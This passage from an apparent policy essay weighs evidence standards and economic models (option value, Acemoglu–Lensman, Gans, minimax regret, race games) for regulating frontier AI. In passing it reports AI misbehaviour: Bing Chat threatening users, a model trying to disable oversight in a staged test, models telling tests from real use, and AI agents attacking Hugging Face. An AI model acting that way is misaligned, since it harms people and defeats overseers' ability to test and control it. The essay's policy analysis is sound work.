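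The case for waiting for more evidence is strongest when a rule is burdensome and hard to repeal. If a legislature bans the publication of model weights, researchers and small companies lose access to the models at once. Companies that sell closed models gain from the ban and will defend it. If the danger later proves small, the people who would have used the open models may never know what they missed, so nobody will campaign hard to repeal the law.

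Bommasani and colleagues also asked researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technology such as a search engine. A chatbot that explains how to grow a virus adds little risk if any student can find the same explanation online. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues measured the model's added effect directly, since both groups could use the internet.

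They recommended more transparency, better monitoring of harm, and an early-warning system that would combine laboratory tests with reports from the real world. They also suggested a "blueprint" matching possible future conditions to policy responses, so that people who disagreed about the future could still agree on what to do if a particular danger appeared.

### How a high standard can hide the evidence

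In February 2025, the computer scientists Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agreed that evidence is indispensable but argued that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that waits for it to become conclusive will systematically neglect some dangers.

Some of the bias in the evidence arises because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Casper and colleagues add that lawyers commonly advise companies against writing down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. An engineer who suspects a fault may therefore leave no record of it, and a legislature that later asks for proof would find little evidence.

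Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. They can easily count a model's openly insulting statements about a group, and developers can train the model to stop making them. The same model may still describe the group in subtly worse terms, which is harder to detect. Many tests meant to measure safety mostly reflect a model's general ability.

A lack of past disasters can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986. If every launch had the same chance of disaster, nine successes would be reasonably consistent with a chance as high as 28%, because a shuttle that dangerous would survive nine launches about 5% of the time (0.72^9). Even the whole shuttle fleet's 24 successful flights could not have ruled out an 11% chance of disaster per launch. A few years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence that more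 capable models are safe.

Finally, much of the research comes from companies that rules would affect, or from academics they have funded. Casper and colleagues compare this with tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which paid for research and publicity that cast doubt on the harm their products caused. They print a doctor's 1965 testimony against hasty action on tobacco next to a passage from a letter by Lofgren and others, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance proves little, because people who asked for more evidence about other alleged dangers were sometimes right.

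Their list of biases also omits those that would make some risks look larger than they are. As the developers' forecasts showed, a company can gain from exaggerating how powerful its models are, and researchers who specialise in a danger have reasons to find it important. These biases are another reason to open companies' records to outsiders, who could then check alarming claims as well as reassuring ones.

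### Process rules and substantive rules

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with an AI system, from process rules, which limit how developers do their work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and nutrition labels are their example of a process rule.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" accepts that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But it argues that poor understanding strengthens the case for process rules, such as making developers register their models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The paper lists 15 such "evidence-seeking" measures, most of which require documents, and their first purpose is to produce information about a technology's risks and effects. By the paper's count, the EU had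 fully adopted nine by February 2025, while the United States and Britain had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

They call the cost of registration "practically negligible" compared with the possible harm from AI. This is probably true of a form that takes an afternoon, but it is less convincing for a yearly audit. A long list of documents can divert safety staff from more urgent work, as Amodei said had happened under Anthropic's own policy. An assessment required before a company can release a model is also partly substantive, since it delays the release.

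SB 1047 contained both process rules and substantive ones. The requirements for published plans, audits and incident reports were process rules. The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models was substantive, and it depended on the tests that Lofgren said did not exist. The bill's supporters and opponents were often arguing about different parts of it, since supporters usually defended the process rules and opponents usually attacked the substantive ones.

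### The charge about affiliations

Casper and colleagues also accused five of the essay's seventeen authors of not disclosing relevant for-profit affiliations. One was a vice-president at Meta, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies, including Li's World Labs. In October 2024 the essay's authors had added a disclaimer that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that all were giving personal views. Casper and colleagues report this in a footnote, but object that it still did not disclose the conflicts.

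All seventeen published a revised argument with three new co-authors in July 2025. It listed outside positions for ten of the twenty, including three of the five whom Casper and colleagues had singled out. Readers of the original essay should have had that information, since it affects how much to trust the authors' judgement. But the essay's arguments don't depend on who made them, and one of the seventeen, Narayanan, has spent years criticising AI companies' claims.

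### How far the two sides still differ

By July 2025 the two groups agreed on many points. In its revised argument, one group acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used scientific uncertainty to prevent regulation, and cited Casper and colleagues' paper. It now wanted governments to make major AI companies disclose their safety practices to the public, to monitor harm after release, and to protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. It also recommended defences, such as more secure software, that would be useful even if AI proved less dangerous than feared.

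The two groups still disagree about how forcefully governments should act. Bommasani and his co-authors would encourage companies to test models before release, while Casper and colleagues would let governments require it. Bommasani's group thinks a fixed limit on training compute is too crude to determine by itself which companies a rule covers. Casper and colleagues accept that compute is a poor measure of danger, but would use it for process rules until governments can evaluate models themselves. Bommasani's group also places more weight on marginal risk, which Casper and colleagues say will always be partly speculative for models that do not exist yet.

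*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which academics wrote at Governor Newsom's request, took no position on any particular bill. It did clarify that "empirical evidence" could include simulations, adversarial tests, theory and comparisons with past technologies, as well as observed harm. It noted that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. AI is a harder case, because physicists understand explosions far better than anyone understands how society will respond to AI.

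They also found that the evidence had changed since the veto. Anthropic had added safeguards against weapons-related misuse to a new model because it could not rule out the need for them, and an OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not include SB 1047's ban on releasing risky models.

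### The precautionary principle

People who want to act before the evidence is conclusive often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has a strong form and a form that weighs costs. The strong form requires anyone who introduces a technology to prove that it is safe before using it. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners wrote in 1998, comes close to this view. A law that denied AI developers a licence until they proved their models safe would also come close.

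The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the cautious one. If a regulator keeps a diagnostic AI out of hospitals until its maker proves it safe, some patients may die of diseases it would have detected. A regulator who applied the principle consistently would have to forbid the delay as well. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give clear guidance only because people overlook some of the risks.

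Under the cost-weighing form of the precautionary principle, uncertainty alone does not justify delay, but a government still has to show that a measure is worth its cost. Governments agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that where a threat is serious or irreversible, lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In 2000 the European Commission added that officials should compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, keep the measure proportionate, and review it as the science improves.

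Nassim Taleb and several colleagues proposed in 2014 to keep a strict version of the precautionary principle only for risks of ruin, meaning irreversible harm on a very large scale. Small risks of this kind add up if people keep taking them. With a 1% chance of ruin each year, the chance of surviving a century is 37% (0.99^100). Limiting the principle to ruin avoids most of Sunstein's objection, since few technologies could ruin a whole society. But experts disagree about whether AI is one of them.

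### The case for permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, would put the burden of proof on the regulator. In his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. He warned that if a government bases policy on worst-case scenarios, the best cases will never come about.

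Thierer argues that neither inventors nor officials can foresee every use of a new product, so both learn mainly from what happens when people try it. An approval system stops many of those trials, including some that would have revealed a better or safer design. He also argues that the law already provides remedies after harm occurs, such as product liability and consumer protection, and that people adapt to new technologies. His main example is the American internet of the 1990s, which the government mostly left alone and which produced many of the world's most valuable companies.

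The California report uses the internet to support a different conclusion. The internet's first designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and researchers warned in the 1970s that computer systems were insecure. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that spread further than he intended and compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, its weaknesses were expensive to remove. Both accounts may be right, because the same open design could have made the network easy both to build on and to attack.

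Thierer's approach works best when harm is limited, visible and possible to compensate. A court can order a company to pay for a faulty appliance. It can do much less if nobody can identify the model an attacker used, or if the damage exceeds the developer's assets. Thierer accepts an exception where someone makes a compelling case, so he too needs a standard for judging evidence of harm that has not happened yet.

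### Can a probability of catastrophe guide policy?

A cost-benefit test requires a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can give a useful one for an AI catastrophe. Casper and colleagues quote them as calling the idea of estimating such probabilities "not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate predictions.

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor considered three ways of estimating a risk. An insurer uses the record of similar cases, but humanity has never built a superhuman machine. An astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics, but there is no comparable theory for AI. That leaves the third way, personal judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

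A good record on ordinary questions would not show which group was right. If no catastrophe occurs, the 3% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0009 and the 0.38% forecast gets about 0.00001. Both scores are close to perfect, even though the forecasts differ eight-fold. There will be only one such case, and telling the forecasters apart would take dozens.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that when a government restricts people's freedom, it owes them reasons they can examine. Expressing an expert's hunch as a percentage does not make it such a reason.

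This is a strong objection to basing a law on a single number. But a government cannot avoid probabilities altogether, because whenever it rejects a rule as too expensive, it acts as if the chance of the harm were below some level. It can still look for rules that make sense over a wide range of probabilities, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

### Four earlier cases

Governments have faced uncertain dangers before, with very different results.

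| Case | What people knew before the main decision | Who knew it | What governments did | What the error cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Smokers died younger and got more lung cancer | Independent scientists, and companies in more detail | The US required a weak warning label from 1966 | Millions of early deaths, some of them avoidable |
| Ozone layer | Chemistry predicted damage; later, scientists found a hole over Antarctica | Independent scientists | Some countries banned spray cans in the 1970s; many agreed to cuts in 1987 | Decades of thinner ozone, but not the far greater loss that scientists feared |
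| Civilian nuclear power | Radiation causes cancer; the chance of a major accident was uncertain | Government agencies and the industry | Rules became stricter, and Germany later closed its plants | More air pollution and higher costs; how much is disputed |
| US Audio Home Recording Act | Many people copied music at home | Record companies, device makers and Congress | Set copying limits and fees for digital recorders | Small direct cost; the law missed the computer |

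The harm from tobacco was already happening, and evidence for it was strong by the mid-1950s. The California report describes how companies confirmed the danger in their own research while publicly emphasising doubt. After the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health official, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, the companies lobbied for a mild one-line warning on cigarette packets, and weak federal rules stopped states from doing more. In 1998 the companies agreed to payments estimated at $200–240 billion over the first 25 years. The demand for more evidence protected companies that already had it, which supports compulsory disclosure. This does not show that AI companies are hiding anything comparable, and the California report says it does not assume they share the tobacco companies' motives.

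Governments acted to protect the ozone layer on the basis of theory, before anyone had measured serious damage. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone. The United States banned most spray cans that used them in 1978. The size of the danger was still uncertain: in 1979 America's National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 16% of ozone would eventually be lost, but by 1984 its estimate was only 2–4%. Then in 1985 British scientists reported a huge seasonal hole over Antarctica that no model had predicted. Governments agreed to cut production of the gases in September 1987, before scientists had conclusively confirmed the cause of the hole, and tightened the limits later. The theory was right about the mechanism but wrong about where and how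 fast the damage would appear. Governments could also act on it fairly cheaply, because manufacturers could find substitutes for most uses.

Nuclear power is the usual example of too much caution, and Winter and Bullock use it too. In the United States, the effects of caution are hard to isolate, because orders for new reactors had already collapsed in the mid-1970s, when electricity demand grew less than utilities expected. The effects are clearer in Germany, which quickly shut down almost half its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, though nothing had changed in the German plants. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the phase-out cost €3–8 billion a year, mostly because burning more fossil fuel shortened people's lives. A government can therefore make the wrong decision in response to a real disaster as easily as in response to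 a speculative one.

Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 because digital recorders could make perfect copies of compact discs. The act required recorders to block copies of copies, and placed a fee on the machines and blank media. Legislators had good evidence that people copied music, but the act did not cover computers, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that it did not cover an early portable MP3 player either. The mistake did little harm partly because the act defined recorders narrowly. A broader definition might have covered every personal computer.

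### What hindsight can distort

People choose such cases because they know how the cases ended. Suppose scientists raise 100 alarms about new technologies, 20 of them correct, and a government ignores half of the correct alarms and half of the false ones. It will have ignored 10 real dangers and 40 false alarms. Historians will write books about the 10 real dangers. A reader of those books would conclude that governments should heed every alarm, although four out of five ignored alarms were false.

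Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, was probably a false alarm. In 1977 American regulators proposed banning it after it caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress stopped the ban but required a warning label, and it removed the label in 2000 after scientists found that the rats' cancer came from a process that does not occur in humans. The tests were sound, but people had misjudged what they meant for humans. Because the government had required a label instead of banning saccharin, the mistake did little damage.

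The California report has this problem too. In its three main cases, on internet security, tobacco and climate change, governments did too little or companies withheld evidence. Its shorter cases, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, describe regulation that worked. None describes a government that acted too early or regulated the wrong thing. Adding nuclear power and home taping makes the selection more balanced, but four cases chosen for their lessons still cannot show how often early action succeeds.

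Hindsight also makes the evidence of the time look clearer than it was. An official reading the 1984 ozone estimate could honestly have thought the danger was shrinking. The fair test is whether officials decided reasonably given the information they had or could easily have obtained.

### Matching the rule to the evidence

No single standard of evidence is right for every rule, since rules differ in what they cost and how easily a government can undo them. A rule that prevents a harm entirely is worth its cost when the probability *p* times the loss *L* exceeds the cost *C*. Many rules remove only a share *e* of the risk, and such a rule is worth its cost if

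p > C / (e × L)

Suppose the possible loss is $100 billion. A strict rule that costs $5 billion and removes the whole risk is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 5%. A disclosure rule that costs $10 million and removes a fiftieth of the risk is worthwhile above 0.5%. Two experts who put the probability at 1% and 10% will disagree about the strict rule, but both should accept disclosure. Someone who puts it at 0.1% would reject both rules, unless the disclosed information was valuable for later decisions.

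The table gives a rough scale. Each row shows the strongest rule that the evidence would usually support by itself.

| Evidence | Example | Strongest rule it usually supports |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Tobacco companies hid what they knew | Public research, expert staff and protection for whistleblowers |
| Theory without measurements | Arguments that capable AI could escape control | Registration, published safety plans and incident reports |
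| Simulations and developers' own tests | A model tries to disable oversight in a staged scenario | Compulsory testing and outside audits |
| Independent tests of a dangerous ability | The British government's tests of Claude Mythos Preview | Safeguards against that danger, and power to delay a release |
| Trials with people, or serious incidents | The biology trial; the attack on Hugging Face | Lasting limits on release, if the results show a large effect |
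| Repeated harm with a known cause | Intimate images made without consent | Bans and criminal penalties |

The quality of the evidence can matter more than its type. The theory about ozone rested on chemistry that others could check in a laboratory, so it justified more action than a theory about the motives of future machines does. Tests can also mislead. OpenAI's model did better than most virologists on an exam, but AI gave novices no clear benefit in the trial by Hong and colleagues. A government should require less evidence when the harm would be irreversible, or when companies hold the missing evidence and could easily disclose it.

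By this standard, California had enough evidence in 2024 for most of SB 1047's process rules, including the reporting requirements that Lofgren and Eshoo praised. The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models was harder to justify, because it depended on tests that researchers had not yet developed, and the evidence for the harms it targeted was mostly theory and companies' own reports. By December 2026 the evidence on cybersecurity was much stronger. Government testers had measured models' hacking ability, and AI agents had attacked a real company, so a power to delay the release of models that were dangerously good at hacking was reasonable. For biological weapons, the public evidence still consisted mainly of developers' own tests and the novice trial. This evidence was enough to justify requiring independent tests and temporary safeguards, but not a permanent ban.

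## What does economic theory say about acting before the harm is known?

A government can usually wait, learn more and decide on a rule later, whereas a cost-benefit test covers only a single decision to accept or reject it. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when waiting is worthwhile, and since 2023 several have modeled this problem for AI. Their advice ranges from spreading adoption over decades to speeding it up, mainly because they assume different things about how people discover harm.

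### The value of keeping a choice open

The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. For example, a government can preserve a wild valley now and still build a dam there later, but it cannot get the valley back once the dam is built. If people will learn more about what the valley is worth, even a government that does not mind taking risks has a reason to postpone the dam.

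Suppose an AI system would bring $10 billion of benefits in each of two periods. There is a 25% chance that it would also do $60 billion of damage in the second period. At the start of that period, everyone will learn whether the system is harmful, but nobody will be able to remove it if it is already in use.

A government that allows the system at once can expect 10 + 10 − 0.25 × 60, or $5 billion. This is more than zero, so the system passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. A government that waits gives up the first $10 billion, but it learns whether the system is safe and can allow it only if it is. It can expect 0.75 × 10, or $7.5 billion, so waiting is better.

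The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example, this value is the full $7.5 billion, because a government that waited and learned nothing would refuse the system and gain nothing. If the government could withdraw the system after learning that it was harmful, it should allow the system immediately, for an expected gain of $17.5 billion.

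Laws can be irreversible too. If the government imposes a ban it can never repeal, it gets nothing in either period, which is worse than allowing the system immediately. The ban worth $7.5 billion ends after one period. Option value therefore supports putting expiry dates on laws as much as it supports caution about technology. A law can also leave costs behind after its repeal, and the OECD gives the example of equipment that has only one use. If a government makes developers build special secure data centres and later finds them unnecessary, it can drop the rule, but the companies cannot recover the money.

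The result holds for all-or-nothing decisions, but it can fail when a government chooses how much of something to allow and each extra unit brings a smaller benefit than the last.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's rule for adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) asks whether slowing down a promising technology could ever make sense. In its model, each sector of the economy uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that is improving faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, sectors that have adopted it will try to switch back, but some will be unable to.

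Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming at all. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate λ per year, so each year without a disaster is mild evidence that there will be none. By Bayes's rule, each such year multiplies the odds of disaster, μ/(1 − μ), by e^(−λ). With λ = 0.1, a probability that starts at 20% falls to about 13% after five years without a disaster.

A sector that is considering adoption can compare adopting now with waiting a little longer. Waiting costs it the extra output of the new technology for that time, but protects it from being caught if the disaster arrives in the meantime. It should adopt when

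αQN − QO > μλη × [ QO/(ρ − gO) + (δ − α)QN/(ρ − gN) ]

The left side is the yearly gain. QN and QO are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μλ is the yearly chance of disaster, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the loss to a sector that cannot switch back. It loses the old technology's output forever and suffers damage of δQN a year, offset by the αQN it still produces. ρ is the discount rate, and dividing by ρ − gO or ρ − gN converts a yearly amount that grows at gO or gN into a present value.

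If a new technology is 50% better than the old one (α = 1, QO = 1, QN = 1.5), with η = 0.5, λ = 0.1, ρ = 0.05, gO = 0.01 and δ = 2, the yearly gain is 0.5. If the new technology improves by 3% a year, the loss to a stuck sector is 1/0.04 + 1.5/0.02, or 100. The sector should then adopt when 0.5 > μ × 0.1 × 0.5 × 100, or when μ is below 10%. The table compares 3% growth with 4% growth, starting from a 20% probability of disaster.

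| Yearly growth of the new technology | Loss if stuck | Adopt when the probability of disaster is below | Wait with the quality gap held fixed | Wait if the gap widens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | 10% | 8.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 4% | 175 | 5.7% | 14.2 years | 9.5 years |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the faster a new technology improves, the longer society should wait to adopt it. Damage grows with capability, so a better technology does more harm when it goes wrong. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses little of them. Acemoglu and Lensman show that adoption falls to zero as the technology's growth rate, gN, approaches the discount rate.

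Faster growth does not always delay adoption. In the early years it can bring adoption forward by widening the quality gap, and the result can reverse if, after a disaster, the technology would still produce more than it destroyed. In the abstract of the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) limit the result to cases where damages are large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

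Companies adopt too early in the model because they bear only part of the damage. If a company in the example with 3% growth bore half the damage, its own loss from being stuck would be 25 instead of 100. It would adopt at any probability below 40%, and therefore at once. A tax on use could correct this, but officials would need to know the likely damage in each sector. When they don't know it, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with little potential for harm may use the technology freely and the most dangerous ones must wait until a set date.

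In their illustration, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. These figures depend on rough guesses. For the initial probability of disaster, they doubled AI experts' median estimate of existential risk, which was 10%, to allow for lesser disasters. They acknowledge that such parameters are hugely uncertain, and that society learns at the same rate in their model whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

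### Gans's reply

Economists have long disputed this assumption about learning. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explained that Arrow and Fisher had assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. This may be reasonable for a valley, since biologists can study it before anyone develops it. But if people learn about a technology's harms only by using it, a government that delays its use will know no more at the end of the delay than at the start.

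Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, built a two-period model on that basis. Each unit of AI use brings a benefit *b* and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The government assigns probability μ to AI being harmful and chooses a level of use *x* between 0 and 1. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period is also *x*, rising from zero with no use to certainty with full use. Here δ is the discount factor (the weight on the second period), not damage as before.

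Suppose first that the government can reverse adoption. Full use brings an expected b − μd in the first period. In the second, the government keeps AI if it is safe and drops it if not, which is worth δ(1 − μ)b. The total is positive when

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but its own expression for the total implies a plus sign. With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the threshold is about 39%. The minus sign would raise it to 61% and lead a government to accept AI in cases where it should expect a loss. A government with no chance to learn should accept AI only below b/d, or 25%, so the chance to learn justifies some use that would otherwise be too dangerous.

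If adoption is irreversible, the government can expand use later but cannot reduce it. As long as it would expand to full use after seeing no harm, its expected payoff is

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) × x(1 − x)

The last part is the value of learning. It is zero when *x* is 0, because the government learns nothing, and when *x* is 1, because it has no choices left. The best level of use between those limits is

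x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b))

For a prior of 20% this gives 0.69. The manuscript prints a different formula, which gives 0.94 but does not maximise the manuscript's own expression for the payoff. The table shows the best level of first-period use for three priors.

| Probability that AI is harmful | No chance to learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
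| 20% | Full | Full | 0.69 |
| 27% | None | Full | 0.45 |
| 35% | None | Full | None |

A government that sees a 27% chance that AI is harmful would reject it if it could learn nothing more. But if a limited trial might show that wider use is safe, the government should allow one, even if it can never withdraw what it has allowed. At 35%, the trial is no longer worth the risk.

Gans also considers "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harm without anyone adopting AI. In that case, when adoption is irreversible, he reaches the same conclusion as Acemoglu and Lensman, which is to delay. The two models are therefore compatible, and a government has to work out which one describes the danger it faces.

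### Misuse, job loss and loss of control

To choose between the models, a government needs to know whether people can discover the harm without widespread use, and whether they can undo adoption afterwards. Both matter a great deal in Acemoglu and Lensman's rule. In the example with 3% growth, reducing the chance that adoption can't be undone from 50% to 10% raises the highest probability of disaster at which a government should adopt from 10% to 50%. A government that initially puts the probability at 20% should then adopt at once. The threshold also rises to 50% if a disaster would take 50 years to arrive on average instead of 10, because the danger in any one year is then small and a few years without a disaster reveal little.

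According to Gans, laboratory studies work for things that behave the same way in the laboratory and in the world, such as drugs and building materials. They work less well when the outcome depends on how people respond. A test can show that a chatbot writes good school essays, but not whether pupils will stop trying to learn once they all have it.

For misuse, tests can reveal the dangerous ability, as the British government's hacking tests did for Claude Mythos Preview. Waiting for misuse to appear is less informative. The lack of obvious misuse in the first few months after GPT-2's release was little evidence about spam, which language models came to dominate only years later. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to wait applies much better to publishing a model's weights, which nobody can recall, than to running the model as a service on the company's own computers. The company can withdraw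 a service or offer it to only a few customers at first.

Gans's model fits job loss better. Researchers cannot learn in a laboratory how thousands of employers will reorganise, or whether displaced workers will find other jobs. A ban on office use of AI would protect some workers for a time, but it would also stop researchers from finding out which workers need help. Employers can partly reverse the change by hiring people again. Rehiring does not restore the years a worker lost, but money can make up for some of the damage. The case for delay is therefore weaker than it is for a danger that could kill many people.

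Neither model fits loss of control well. Because AI systems might escape human control permanently, it would be reckless to learn about the danger by putting them into full use. That favours delay and testing, but AI systems increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests that reveal no problems are weaker evidence of safety than Acemoglu and Lensman's rule assumes. Delaying adoption might not prevent the danger either, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

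The ability to undo a technology also depends on having a replacement. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) describes how nuclear companies settled on light-water reactors after submarine designers chose them, although heavy-water reactors probably had safety advantages. By the time people worried about safety, the alternatives had fallen behind. In the paper's model of two competing technologies, making companies pay for harm afterwards works better in many scenarios than restricting a technology in advance, because a company that expects to pay for possible harm takes it into account from the beginning. This approach requires that the company can afford to pay.

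### Choosing without agreed probabilities

All these calculations start from a probability of disaster, which people dispute under deep uncertainty. Minimax regret, a method the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, does not require a probability. A policy's regret is the difference between its result and the best result that any available policy would have achieved in the same circumstances. The method is to choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

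The table gives invented results for three policies, in billions of dollars.

| Policy | If the danger is small | If the danger is large | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 100 | −300 | 310 |
| Test models and delay dangerous ones | 85 | −40 | 50 |
| Strict limits on all advanced AI | 20 | 10 | 80 |

If the danger is small, testing brings 15 less than having no new rules. If it is large, testing brings 50 less than strict limits. The largest regret from testing is therefore 50, the lowest of the three policies. A government that cared only about the worst possible result would choose strict limits, and so might someone who held the strong form of the precautionary principle. Minimax regret also counts the benefits that strict limits would give up.

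Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and his colleagues developed at RAND, relies less on any single formula. Analysts run each proposed policy through a computer model many times under different assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, then revise it and try again. In the small example, testing has the highest expected value whenever the probability of a large danger is between about 5% and 57%. Experts who put it at 10% and 50% can therefore support the same policy. Someone who puts it at 1% would still prefer no new rules, but the disagreement narrows to whether the probability is above or below about 5%.

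The results of both methods depend on which dangers and policies the analyst includes. If the largest danger were ten times as bad, the result would be −3,000 without rules and −400 with testing, and strict limits would have the smallest maximum regret. Adding a policy can also change the choice between the others. An emergency defence programme, for example, might lose $50 billion if the danger were small and gain $100 billion if it were large. If the analyst added this programme to the original figures, the largest regret would rise to 140 for testing but only to 90 for strict limits. Minimax regret would then favour strict limits, although the estimates for them had not changed. An official could therefore get a preferred answer by choosing which policies to list.

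Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, use worst-case reasoning to study how to regulate a company that may know more than its regulator and be more willing to take risks. In their model, people learn both by using a technology and by waiting, and nobody can reduce its scale later. They show that the best worst-case guarantee comes from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the company may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The company may expand more slowly than the cap allows. It is likely to do so when it has learned bad news or expects to learn something useful, and in either case the slower pace benefits society.

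Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, of the policies with the best guarantee, this is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway through. Their model assumes that the company and the regulator start with the same probability that the technology is harmful, so the limit protects against hidden knowledge and motives but not against disagreement over that probability. They leave open where the limits should be and how anyone would enforce them. In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, they wrote that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

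### Rivals who may not wait

The government in Acemoglu and Lensman's model decides for the whole economy and has no competitors, so it can wait eight or fourteen years. A real government has to consider what other countries will do while it waits. In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leading country can pause alone for 12 months before its follower overtakes it. That result partly reflects the model's assumption of a 12-month catch-up time. But if it is roughly right, the leader cannot learn much by waiting in the way Acemoglu and Lensman describe. Even with λ = 0.1, twice the rate in their illustration, a year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of one only from 20% to about 18%.

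A high enough risk of disaster can give rival companies a reason not to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour that neither company would gain by abandoning on its own. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and it is in each company's interest to keep to the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

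Suppose that racing would raise both companies' profits by 10% a year and that safety research advances half as fast as the companies could. Staying at the pace of safety research then lowers their profit growth by five percentage points. If they start level with each other and with safety research, both do better by holding back whenever racing carries a risk equivalent to more than 5% a year. They may still race if each expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress for a time, because one can build a lead before the other responds.

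*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two countries. If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, pausing is in each country's own interest even if the other continues. If the risk is lower, each may prefer a joint pause but fear being the only one to stop, so the outcome depends on trust.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, a country may deploy a very advanced system even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects coming second to be worse. A voluntary pause would not remove the fear of coming second. The models differ in how much a country loses by coming second and whether it has time to respond when its rival moves. They also assume the players know how large the risk is. If one government thinks a catastrophe is likely and the other thinks it is a fantasy, the first may want to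 pause under any conditions while the second may refuse to pause at all.

### An industry that gains political power

Gans's advice to learn by use is most attractive when a government can reverse what it has allowed. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that governments become less able to do this as the industry grows, because it gains money, employees and supporters that it can use to block rules. This is a political form of Collingridge's dilemma.

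Callander makes his argument without a formal model, but Gans's example suggests how much it matters. With a 35% prior, full adoption was worthwhile if the government was certain to be able to reverse it. If lobbying might block a reversal, full adoption is better than none only when the government has at least about an 80% chance of reversing it. Callander would therefore give an agency clear authority over AI early, before anyone knows exactly what it should require. He would also try to keep the parts of the industry with the most money separate from those with the most jobs, so that no single group of companies has every source of political influence.

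The events of 2026 only partly support Callander. The AI industry's election money went to both sides of the debate over regulation. He also lists public sympathy as a source of an industry's power, but AI companies lost some of that sympathy as they grew, partly because of data centres.

### Harms too large to learn from

Learning is useful only if someone can act on it. In Gans's reversible case, the government withdraws AI in the second period after a harmful first one. Human extinction would leave no second period, so neither heavy use nor fast learning would help. Society also survives the disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where some sectors are stuck with the new technology and others return to the old one.

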